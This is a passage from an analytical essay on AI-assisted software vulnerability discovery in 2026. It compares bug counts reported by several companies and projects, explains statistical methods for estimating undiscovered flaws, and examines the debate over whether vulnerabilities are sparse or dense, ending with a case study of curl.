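Trail of Bits publishes similar figures for its AI-assisted search of 70 open-source code bases. By late October 2026 it had reported 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 had proposed fixes that had not been merged. The remaining 1,357 had no fix under way, and the published figures don't show how many of those are confirmed bugs. The share fixed is 23%, compared with 12% for Anthropic. Trail of Bits writes many of the fixes itself, which probably helps.

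Its list also shows how much a total depends on what counts as one flaw. Dozens of entries describe different kinds of malformed message that stop Scapy, a tool for analysing network traffic, from recording. One could count these as dozens of flaws or as a single failure to keep recording after an error.

OpenAI's model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. A third of them were under public discussion, so some may not have been new. A "security issue" may also be less serious in Linux than in Firefox, because kernel developers readily assign CVE numbers.

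Raw AI findings can need heavy filtering before they are reported. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. FuzzingBrain, the team that uses AI to write fuzzing harnesses, had filed 103 vulnerabilities in 56 projects by its latest count. Maintainers had confirmed 70, and the other 33 were still in progress. The team rejected many crashes before filing and puts its false positive rate after that filtering at under 5%.

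Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs in its own products with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the findings were false, though the rate fell once the company gave the models more information about its systems. Microsoft used AI to find 16 new vulnerabilities in the parts of Windows that handle networking and logins.

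Different models also find different flaws. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects with the same instructions and checks. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that they produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct potential issues. Only one came from all three models, 20 came from two, and 100 from just one. Unless most of the 100 are errors that Echo's checks missed, each model overlooked most of what the others found.

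### What the critics dispute

Some arguments about these yields concern whether Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations. Their number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks the new model's advantage in discovery lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

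AISLE, a company that sells an AI bug-finding system, reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models it tested recognised a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, though only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Critics replied that AISLE had given the models the relevant code along with hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the right place in a large program. When the code-scanning company Semgrep gave several models the right files but no hints, none identified either flaw. AISLE's result is still relevant because people looking for flaws can divide a program into small pieces and have a cheap model check them all, though this produces many false alarms.

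Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds more than other models, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without seeing the details. Anthropic withholds the details because attackers could use descriptions of unfixed flaws. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each report in its ledger so that people can later check that the report hasn't been rewritten, but the fingerprint can't show that the flaw is real. In November, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, still agreed that the number of critical flaws coming to light meant "a new world".

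Which model is best at finding flaws has little bearing on how many exist. The OpenBSD flaw had been there for 27 years, regardless of which model found it or how much the search cost. If Epoch AI is right that spending explains much of the surge, earlier models could have found many flaws that stayed hidden because nobody had paid for the search. If AISLE's critics are right, fewer agents could find such flaws unaided, but there are just as many flaws.

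Schneier's complaint about withheld details matters much more, because errors and duplicates change the count and outsiders can't check most of the 37,966 candidates. Most of these organisations also publish their totals without saying how much searching they did. This matters because if a quick search finds a thousand flaws, more probably remain than if an exhaustive search finds a thousand.

Most of the detailed figures also come from open-source software, which anyone can search. Much less is public about the systems that run hospitals, power stations and factories. According to Cybersecurity Dive, much of America's industrial machinery is old, insecure and poorly maintained, but Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators to search for flaws.

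## Estimating the flaws nobody has found yet

We can estimate the number of unknown flaws from the number of known ones if we also know something about the search, such as how quickly the rate of new finds fell or how often two people found the same flaw. Ecologists also have to estimate the number of animals they can't count directly, and several of the methods used for software come from ecology.

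### Removing what you catch

The simplest method needs one team and two equal searches. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explains it with frogs. A biologist hunts frogs in a pond for a fixed time, catches 78 and takes them away. A week later, an equally long hunt catches 57. If each hunt catches the same fraction p of the frogs present, the second catch should be 1 − p times the first. Since 57/78 is 0.73, p is about 27%. With n₁ and n₂ for the two catches, the number of frogs at the start was

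N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂) = 78² / 21 ≈ 290

About 155 frogs were therefore still in the pond after both hunts.

The estimate depends heavily on the small difference between the two catches. If the second hunt had caught 67 frogs, the estimate would have been 553, and if it had caught 47, 196. Chance alone would typically change the difference by about 12 frogs, so 290 is a rough figure even if the assumptions hold.

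For software, Geer suggests treating each patch as a frog removed from the pond, though he notes that one patch may fix several flaws. A bigger problem is that people rarely search equally hard twice. The two AI searches of Firefox found 22 vulnerabilities and then 271. The second search was so much stronger that the formula gives a total of minus two.

### Two teams and their overlap

Capture–recapture needs two searches of the same pond but doesn't require them to be equally thorough. In Geer's example, the biologist catches 41 frogs, marks them with bands and puts them back. A week later she catches 62, of which six have bands. The banded frogs should make up the same share of the pond as of the second catch, so with m for the overlap,

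N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424

When the overlap is this small, Geer recommends a corrected formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 377.

Suppose two testers search the courier firm's delivery log separately. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are the same. The simple formula estimates the total at 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 flaws. The testers have found 30 different ones between them, so an estimated 30 remain unfound. This assumes that the testers worked independently, that every flaw was equally easy to find, and that nobody fixed or added any flaws between the two searches.

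Vander Wiel and Votta studied what happens when such assumptions fail in design reviews, where several engineers look for faults in the same document. They used simulations because they couldn't control how hard real faults were to find. According to Geer, they recommended sorting the faults by difficulty and estimating each group separately, as long as more than one reviewer finds some of the faults in each group. The hardest flaws are the least likely to be found by more than one reviewer.

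Planted flaws can replace the banded frogs. Leverett and colleagues mention using them to measure what share of flaws a team of testers finds. The AI systems in DARPA's contest found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 25 real ones. If they were equally good at finding both kinds, the programs contained 25 × 63 / 54 ≈ 29 real flaws, and only about four remain unfound. That is very hard to believe of software with millions of lines, and the real flaws were probably harder to find than the planted ones.

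### The chance that the next input reveals something new

A fuzzer may try millions of inputs without finding a single vulnerability, which leaves nothing to compare between two searches. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each input as an animal caught in a forest and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The estimate uses a formula that Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, now called the Good–Turing estimator:

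U = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs tried so far, f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has produced, and U is the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour. If many behaviours have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images, and counted each path through the code as a species. The totals in the last row of the table use a related formula by the statistician Anne Chao. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of paths found, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice.

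| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was well above this final estimate, and the 24-hour estimate was lower than the number of paths AFL eventually found.

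None of the inputs crashed the program. Because a crash would have counted as a new species, U is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability that the sanitizer can detect. But at OSS-Fuzz's 2017 rate of 10 trillion inputs a day, even a one-in-a-billion chance per input would come up 10,000 times a day. The limit also applies only to the fuzzer's own random inputs, and an attacker who has read the code doesn't choose inputs at random.

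The estimator assumes that the chance of producing each behaviour stays the same during the search. Coverage-guided fuzzers like AFL break this assumption, because each input they keep makes nearby flaws easier to reach. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that the standard estimators then substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested an estimator meant for such fuzzers on eight programs and found its estimates at least about a hundred times too low on all eight.

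When fuzzing is unguided, the estimate tends to be too high. A single run can execute a thousand pieces of code that no earlier run had reached, and the usual method counts each piece separately. In Lee and Böhme's example, there are 1,021 such pieces after 100 runs, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.2. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On four programs with bugs that unguided fuzzing can find within a day, the usual method overestimated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of about 120 to 3,600, and their method overestimated it by a factor of about 40 to 350.

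### Curves fitted to discoveries over time

Researchers can also plot a program's known vulnerabilities against time and fit a curve that levels off at some total. The Alhazmi–Malaiya model, which Colorado State University teaches in a course by one of its inventors, assumes that the rate of discovery depends on both the number of flaws found so far, y, and the number left to find, B − y:

dy/dt = A × y × (B − y)

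Finds are slow at first, when few people use or study the program. They speed up as interest grows, and slow down again as y approaches B. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

y = B / (B × C × e^(−ABt) + 1)

A sets how fast the curve rises, and C depends on the starting point. For Windows 98, the fit gives A = 0.004873, B = 37.7 and C = 0.5543. With t in months, the curve starts at about 2 vulnerabilities and reaches 11 after one year, 30 after two and 37 after three. This implies that after two years people had found about four-fifths of the vulnerabilities they would ever find.

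The inventors' predictions had some success. They expected the vulnerability count for Windows 2000, then 172, to end between 294 and 410. Colorado State University reported that it had reached 250 by mid-2006 and was still rising. They also predicted that people would find very few new vulnerabilities in Red Hat Linux 6.2, and its count stayed at 117. But that version was several years old by then, so the count may have stopped rising because people were no longer looking for flaws in it.

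Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested eight such curves, none of which they had invented, on 30 releases of four web browsers. They checked how closely each curve matched past data and how well it predicted later months. They rejected two curves outright. The Alhazmi–Malaiya curve was best for browsers between one and three years old. It fitted well in 39% of about 3,900 samples, the data ruled it out in 23%, and the rest were inconclusive. Predictions were less accurate for months further ahead.

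In a browser's first year, a straight line best predicted how many flaws would be found over the next few months. A straight line never levels off, so it gives no estimate of the total number of flaws. Forecasts of the CVE catalogue also predict new records without estimating the total. In 2020, forecasts by Leverett and colleagues came within 3% of a year's records on average, far closer than the forecasts for 2026.

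Fitted totals also depend on how people count flaws and versions. In Nguyen and Massacci's example, one Firefox problem had one entry in Mozilla's advisories and three in the National Vulnerability Database. Earlier studies often treated all versions of a program as one, although 30% or more of Firefox's code could change from one version to the next. Nguyen and Massacci also note that researchers no longer looked for flaws in Firefox 2.0 and found them only while studying later versions. The curve for an old version can therefore level off while many of its flaws remain undiscovered.

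### How often people find the same flaw

Records of rediscovery, where two parties independently find the same vulnerability, are the closest thing to large-scale recapture data. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) collected 2,679 vulnerability records, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had reports from at least two parties.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Share |
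|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original, published in July 2017, gave a range of 15% to 20% within a year, but its Chrome data included duplicates that Google's fuzzing system had generated or that one person had submitted several times.

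The true rates are probably higher. People have little reason to report a flaw again once a fix is public, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the fix. Records can also be incomplete. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but only one of them is credited in OpenSSL's records, so it isn't among the two duplicates in the table. But some of the finds weren't fully independent. News of a flaw attracts other researchers to the same code, and several of the Android duplicates were related to Stagefright, a much-publicised flaw in how phones handle media files.

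The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found a much lower rate in a private collection. A research group had developed 207 exploits between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. RAND checked how many of the underlying vulnerabilities had later become public. According to CyberScoop, 0.87% had done so after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. In the Android data, by contrast, 20.2% of the vulnerabilities had a second report within three months.

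The two studies' rates could both be right for the flaws they cover, because the studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues counted matches between any two parties, while RAND counted matches between one group's private stock and everything that became public. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines a match as a flaw that someone both discovered and disclosed, so a flaw that two governments both kept secret would not count. The private group also chose flaws that it could turn into working exploits, and these may be harder to find than the average serious bug. RAND's sample was small, with accurate dates for only about 127 of the flaws.

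If two equally productive groups searched the same software independently and 12.7% of each group's finds overlapped with the other's, the total number of flaws would be about eight times what either group had found. With RAND's overlap of 5.7%, it would be nearly 18 times. These multiples are rough estimates because neither study compared two complete searches of the same code.

### When the searchers use the same AI models

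Duplicate reports became much more common in 2026. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, wrote in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the team had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now got five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said that two people now reported the same bug every day, which had never happened before. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the kernel's documentation now states that several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day.

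Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, also described independent groups using language models to find the same flaw before its fix was public. The developer Douglas Bagnall wrote to Solar Designer's mailing list that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba had more than one report. That is higher than any rate Herr and colleagues found for the four programs, though it is one developer's impression.

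More duplicates don't necessarily mean few flaws are left. If all reports draw on the same set of flaws, the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the number of reports. The kernel team's reports rose about twentyfold, from two or three a week to around 50, so matching pairs should have become about 400 times as common even if nothing else had changed.

The searchers also use similar tools. In TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, blames the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools". But the three different models in Echo's test overlapped little. Of 121 potential issues, 100 were each flagged by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

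Chao's formula can turn these numbers into an estimate. With only three searchers it needs a correction factor of 2/3, so the number of issues that all three models missed is

2/3 × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 167

That makes about 288 in total, more than twice what the models found. But false alarms could inflate this figure, because different models are unlikely to report the same nonexistent flaw. If 40 of the 100 issues reported by only one model were false, the estimate would fall to about 141 real issues, of which the models had found 81.

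### Why the estimates are usually too low

The flaws that two teams both find are mostly easy ones. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 50% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. Each team can expect to find 50 easy flaws and 9 hard ones. If the teams work independently, they will both find about 25 of the same flaws, nearly all of them easy. The capture–recapture formula then gives an estimate of 59 × 59 / 25 ≈ 139 flaws, although the program has 1,000.

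Removal sampling does no better. In the same program, a first search finds 59 flaws and an equal second search finds about 34 of those that remain, so the formula again gives a total of 139. The finds drop quickly because the easy flaws are running out, even though almost all of the hard flaws are still there. Bugcrowd, a company that pays outsiders to find flaws, gave Herr and colleagues some evidence that real flaws also vary in how hard they are to find. Its customers' most severe flaws had duplicate reports 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% for the next level of severity.

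Some flaws can't be found until somebody fixes another one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) compares the blocking bug to a closed door, because the code behind it can't run and any bugs in that code stay hidden. Unlike an animal in a forest, which always has some chance of being caught, these hidden bugs have no chance of being found while the door is closed.

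Shared tools lower the estimated total in a similar way. If two teams using the same model each find 100 flaws, and 80 of those are the same, the formula gives 125. If two teams using different models each find 100 but have only five in common, it gives 2,000. The first program may contain just as many flaws as the second, with the shared model missing the same ones both times.

Changes to the code can make an estimate too high or too low. If developers fix the flaws one team found before the other team starts, the teams' findings won't overlap and the estimate becomes infinite. In the removal method, new code can add flaws between the two searches, so the second search finds more and the estimate is too high. A curve that assumes a fixed total gives too low an estimate if programmers later add flaws. Any estimate also applies only to the version searched, which may no longer be the one in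 use.

### A new method starts the count again

Böhme stresses that a fuzzing estimate covers only the inputs that the fuzzer can generate, and compares this to a net that can't catch animals smaller than its mesh. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) describes 72-hour tests in which some fuzzers stopped finding bugs while others kept finding them in the same programs. A tester who ran only a fuzzer that stopped might have concluded that few bugs were left.

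Searches by AI models can differ just as much. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test of whether AI models could find an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An AI agent working on its own missed the flaw after nearly 12 hours. Leading models found it on some attempts but not others, while a model running on a local computer found it every time, because the simple program controlling it went through the code file by file. If ten teams had used the agent that missed the flaw, the overlap between their findings would have given no sign of it.

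Similarly, estimates based on fuzzers that look only for crashes leave out the courier log's unchecked corrections, no matter how long the fuzzers run or how closely their findings agree. These estimates also don't cover what the firm's planning agent might find, because it would search in yet another way.

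## Whether finding and fixing flaws uses them up

Suppose the courier firm's developers fix one flaw in the delivery log. If the log had five flaws, the planning agent has lost a fifth of its openings. If it had five thousand, the agent has lost almost none, and fixing the rest at one a week would take nearly a century. Schneier raised the question of whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense in 2014, during a debate over whether US intelligence agencies should report the flaws they discover or keep them for spying. If vulnerabilities are sparse, every fix makes software safer, but if they are dense, fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security", as Geer put it in a passage quoted in *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026).

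People in this debate who call vulnerabilities "dense" use the word loosely to mean that there is always another one to find. In mathematics, a set is dense if there is always another element between any two, as with fractions. Spring tried to apply that definition to vulnerabilities and gave up because they have no natural order, so none lies between two others.

### The case for an endless supply

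Eric Rescorla studied how quickly people discovered vulnerabilities in two web servers, Apache and Microsoft's IIS. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos report that he modelled the rate as roughly constant over time. If fixes had been using up the supply, discoveries should have become rarer, so he concluded that finding and fixing vulnerabilities may not make software much more secure. But the rate can also stay steady while the supply shrinks if more people are looking.

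Spring's argument relies on a proof by Alan Turing rather than on counts. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Spring imagines a checker that takes any program, input and state, and reports whether the state is secure. To cover every state, the checker would have to determine which states the program reaches, and therefore whether it stops. No program can do that in general, so no such checker can exist.

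Spring argues that the checker would still be unworkable on real computers, even though their memory is limited, because a program using 3.5 gigabytes has so many possible states that the number has more than eight billion digits, and a program connected to a network can receive input without end. He finds no reason to think that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is limited in practice, and recommends spending on fast patching and on systems that can withstand attacks.

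This shows that no single method can find every flaw in every program, but a particular program may still have few flaws. We also can't infer the number of flaws from the number of states. For example, the courier log's unchecked corrections allow as many bad states as there are possible false logs, but one added check would remove them all. Spring's claim is easier to defend if it means that developers of a large program can rarely confirm that they have found the last flaw.

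Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos offer what they call a formal proof of infinite vulnerabilities. They wrote a 622-line program in C, the Vulnerability Factory, with eleven functions that each contain one well-known type of vulnerability. Whenever the program runs, it also writes and compiles a new module with five more. The modules differ slightly, so that one block of memory has 16 bytes in the first module, 17 in the second, and so on. After k runs, the number of vulnerabilities is

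11 + 5k

This exceeds any fixed limit once k is large enough. Each module is a separate library that a developer could fix without touching the others, so under the paper's reading of the CVE rules, each flaw would get its own CVE number. The set of all vulnerabilities in all software includes these flaws, so it is infinite too.

The proof establishes very little about ordinary programs. There are infinitely many possible programs, so all of them together could contain infinitely many flaws even if none had more than one. The Factory starts with eleven flaws, and a developer could end the series by deleting the part that writes new modules. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that we can learn nothing about programmers' mistakes from a machine built to produce flaws. They answer that the proof concerns whether the flaws exist, regardless of where they came from. They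 also say it may still be possible to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program. That leaves Schneier's question open for any program written for a purpose other than producing flaws, although they say their result resolves the debate.

### The case for running out

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD through 7.5 years and 15 releases. To keep flaws in newer code from masking a decline, they separately counted "foundational" vulnerabilities, which were already present in the first version they studied. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos report a statistically significant decline in the rate at which people found foundational vulnerabilities. The decline was slow, as the median vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years.

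If the number of flaws kept halving every 2.6 years, about one in 1,300 would remain after 27 years. Yet Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in 2026. The more likely explanation is that the decline slowed once the easier flaws were gone, though OpenBSD may also have started with a great many. The study also has the reverse of Rescorla's problem, since the rate of discovery may have fallen partly because people were searching old code less.

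Geer proposed that the US government corner the world market in vulnerabilities by outbidding all other buyers and then making the flaws public. He thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for this to work, which would require sellers to run out of flaws before the government ran out of money.

The most confident claim that flaws can run out came in April 2026, when the Firefox team had just fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that "the defects are finite" and that developers will at last be able to find them all. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.

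According to Mozilla, fuzzers used to miss many bugs that a skilled person could find by reading the code, so an attacker could spend months looking for one such bug while the defender had far too much code to read. Mozilla had found no type of vulnerability, however complex, that people can find and the model can't. It had also seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla does not expect future models to discover completely new kinds of flaws, because Firefox's programmers divide it into modules that people can reason about.

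Any finite program has a finite number of mistakes, in the sense that a finite number of edits would correct them. It is harder to show that there are few enough to find and fix them all. Mozilla's second observation is weak support for this, because a bug often looks findable once somebody has explained it. Being able to find every type of bug also doesn't mean finding every bug. In Echo's test, each of the three models missed most of what the others flagged.

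### How a defender can fix 10,000 bugs and miss one

The security researcher Ross Anderson used some simple arithmetic to show why large numbers of fixes may not help. He started from a result about reliability that he had published with Robert Brady and Robin Ball. When testers fix the bugs they find, the failure rate of a large program after t hours of testing is roughly

failure rate ≈ k / t

where k is a constant for that program. The bugs that cause frequent failures go first. A bug that appears λ times per hour has a chance of e^(−λt) of surviving t hours of testing, so on average it still contributes λe^(−λt) failures per hour. That contribution is largest for bugs that appear about once in t hours. Testers must therefore double their total effort to halve the failure rate, and a program that has had a billion hours of testing fails mostly because of bugs that turn up about once in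 a billion hours.

Anderson's example has a million such bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours. Together they turn up once in every thousand hours. An attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year therefore finds about one. A defender with the source code, a large staff and 10 million hours of testing finds about 10,000. The chance that the attacker's bug is among them is

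1 − e^(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1%

Even if the defender fixes all 10,000, 99% of the bugs remain, and the attacker needs about 1,010 hours instead of 1,000 to find the next one.

The 1% chance does not depend on how many bugs there are. If the program had only 100 bugs of the same difficulty, the defender would still have a 1% chance of having found any given one. But the attacker would find a bug only about once in 10,000 years, so the defender of a program with few flaws is safe mainly because the attacker would rarely find a bug at all.

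The table shows that more searching changes the result. Its middle column keeps Anderson's assumption that all the bugs are equally hard to find. The last column assumes that difficulty varies as widely as the reliability result suggests, and that people have already tested the program for a billion hours. Under those assumptions, the chance equals the defender's share of all the testing so far.

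| Defender's testing | Chance of having the attacker's bug, equal difficulty | Chance, varied difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | 1% | 1% |
| 100 million hours | 10% | 9% |
| 1 billion hours | 63% | 50% |
| 10 billion hours | 99.995% | 91% |

AI might allow a thousandfold increase in searching, which would turn a hopeless defence into a fairly good one. But attackers can use AI too. If the attacker's effort also rises a thousandfold, to a million hours, the attacker finds about 1,000 bugs. The defender would probably miss none of those if all bugs are equally hard to find, but would miss about 90 if their difficulty varies, compared with one before the increase in effort.

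These figures also depend on the two sides searching independently. If both use the same model, the defender is more likely to find whatever the attacker finds, so software makers have a reason to search with the tools attackers can get. This does not help against an attacker with a different tool.

### Few flaws per program, many programs

Robert Graham, another security researcher, answered Schneier's question with the phrase "vulns are sparse, code is dense". He argued that people can make real progress on a heavily studied program such as Chrome or OpenSSL, but that there is so much other software, and it changes so fast, that their efforts hardly affect the total number of flaws.

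Schneier holds a similar view. Spring quotes him as writing that "while vulnerabilities are plentiful, they're not uniformly distributed", so practices that remove many of the easy ones improve security a lot. Spring also cites Dale Peterson and Josh Corman, who consider vulnerabilities dense in medical devices because the makers don't build the devices carefully. On this view, density depends on how people made and checked a program, so it can differ from one program to the next.

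In one comparison, the code that people had searched far more thoroughly beforehand had fewer reported flaws per line, which fits Graham's view well. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes a case from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about two per thousand lines. Of these, 1,000 were rated high severity. When Anthropic's scanner searched the file-transfer tool curl, the more thoroughly searched of the two, in November 2026, it reported 45 vulnerabilities in about 185,000 lines, or about one per 4,000 lines, and rated none of them high. The eightfold gap is only a rough guide, because the tools were different and nobody had yet checked the 3,560 findings.

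### What happened in curl

The curl project offers a good test of whether a search can exhaust the flaws in a program of moderate size. The project has fuzzed its code for years, scanned it with several analysis tools and had five outside audits, and it is unusually open about its flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, estimates that the code runs in 30 billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions.

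In October 2025 the team finished working through 809 possible issues reported by two AI tools. About 15% were real problems. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, a weekly newsletter, judged that the team had mostly done the easy fixes and that there was now "a diminishing return".

A scan with Mythos Preview seemed to confirm this in May 2026. It covered 178,000 lines of curl's code and reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed. The curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that the documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 other bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, notes that earlier AI tools had led to more fixes because they came first and had easier bugs to find, and that new bugs were "slowly becoming harder" to find.

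The number of published vulnerabilities then rose to a record.

| Release in 2026 | Weeks since the previous release | Vulnerabilities | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 7 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 24 June | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 2 September | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 14 October | 6 | 24 | 4.0 |
| 9 December (planned) | 8 | 19 | 2.4 |

The dip in September occurred because the maintainers had accepted no vulnerability reports in July, to recover from overwork. A week before the October release, Stenberg announced that 22 vulnerabilities were pending for it, and two days later there were 24. He also kept underestimating the total for 2026. In April he expected close to 50 vulnerabilities, and in June more than 70. With the 19 due in December, the total will be about 88, compared with about 170 in all the project's earlier years.

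AISLE found 35 of curl's vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person has ever found. Eighteen of them were apparently made public with the October release. AISLE told SecurityWeek that curl's "easy bugs are long gone" and that the rest are in places such as old protocols and easily forgotten code. Because AISLE had found so many flaws, the May scan's yield of only one was little evidence that curl was running out of them.

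Most of the new flaws were minor. Eight of the nine published in September had low severity and the other had medium. But on 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported the first high-severity flaw in curl for about three years. In principle it let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks an attack would rarely succeed, because many details would have to be right at once. He thinks a crash is much more likely. Still, the flaw was serious, and it turned up after many scans that had found only minor ones.

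On 5 November Anthropic's scanner sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, compared with a rate of about 15% or 16% earlier in the year.

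The fall from 15% to 11% doesn't show much, because the team had meanwhile become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg complains that AI models produce strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, then treat every small discrepancy as a vulnerability. He calls the number of possible combinations "almost infinite". By the autumn, the team was classing many such cases as ordinary bugs. Curl may therefore have an almost endless supply of trivial flaws and far fewer serious ones, with the total depending on which flaws the maintainers count.

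There are a few signs of a slowdown. Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October reported about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities. Six weeks later, the number waiting for release had risen only to nineteen. In one week of November, the project received just eight reports and confirmed none of them (Stenberg's newsletter of 21 November). But even if 11% of reports still described vulnerabilities, a batch of eight would contain none about 40% of the time. The project had also begun handling minor reports in public, which may have changed who submits them. In the first week of December, the project received another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner, all of low severity, which the team put off until after the release (Stenberg's newsletter of 5 December).

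Other projects show even less sign of running out of flaws. Microsoft fixed 167 flaws in one monthly release in the spring of 2026, which was then close to a record, and its autumn releases were several times larger. Chrome fixed 127 flaws in one spring update, up from 30. The Chrome figures date from when people had only just begun to search with the new models, so a fall at that stage would have been surprising.

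### The age of newly found flaws

In *Approaching zero bugs*, Stenberg proposes a way to tell whether a project is running out of flaws. If tools can find almost all the vulnerabilities in a program, they should soon be finding only recently added ones, so the age of vulnerabilities when they are found should fall towards zero. Curl has the necessary data because Stenberg traces every confirmed vulnerability to the change that introduced it.

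The median age of curl's vulnerabilities has hardly changed. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (Stenberg, 2024) gave it as 2,583 days, or a little over seven years, across 161 vulnerabilities in December 2024. It was about six years in July 2025, about seven in May 2026, and just over six in June, after the 18 new vulnerabilities came out. The average stayed at about eight years throughout. Stenberg concluded in the spring that curl was "not close" to zero bugs, and he still thought so in his newsletter of 26 June, although he was convinced that the flood of reports would end eventually.

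People kept finding very old flaws in curl. In July 2025, *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2025) counted twelve that had existed for over twenty years before anyone fixed them. By June 2026 there were at least twenty, including one from March 2001 that set a new record for age.

These medians cover all the vulnerabilities in the project's history, so a new batch can shift them only slightly, and the latest finds are more informative by themselves. curl's *CVEs* lists the first version each flaw affected, and that version's release date gives the flaw's age. The nine flaws published in September had been in released versions for 15 months to 11 years, with a median of about six years, which agrees with Stenberg's reading.

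But the test reacts slowly. If searchers are equally likely to find old flaws and new ones, removing half of the old flaws leaves the ages of the other half unchanged. A simple model shows how slow this can be. Suppose programmers add a flaws a year and searchers find a fraction p of the stock each year. The stock then settles at

S = a / p

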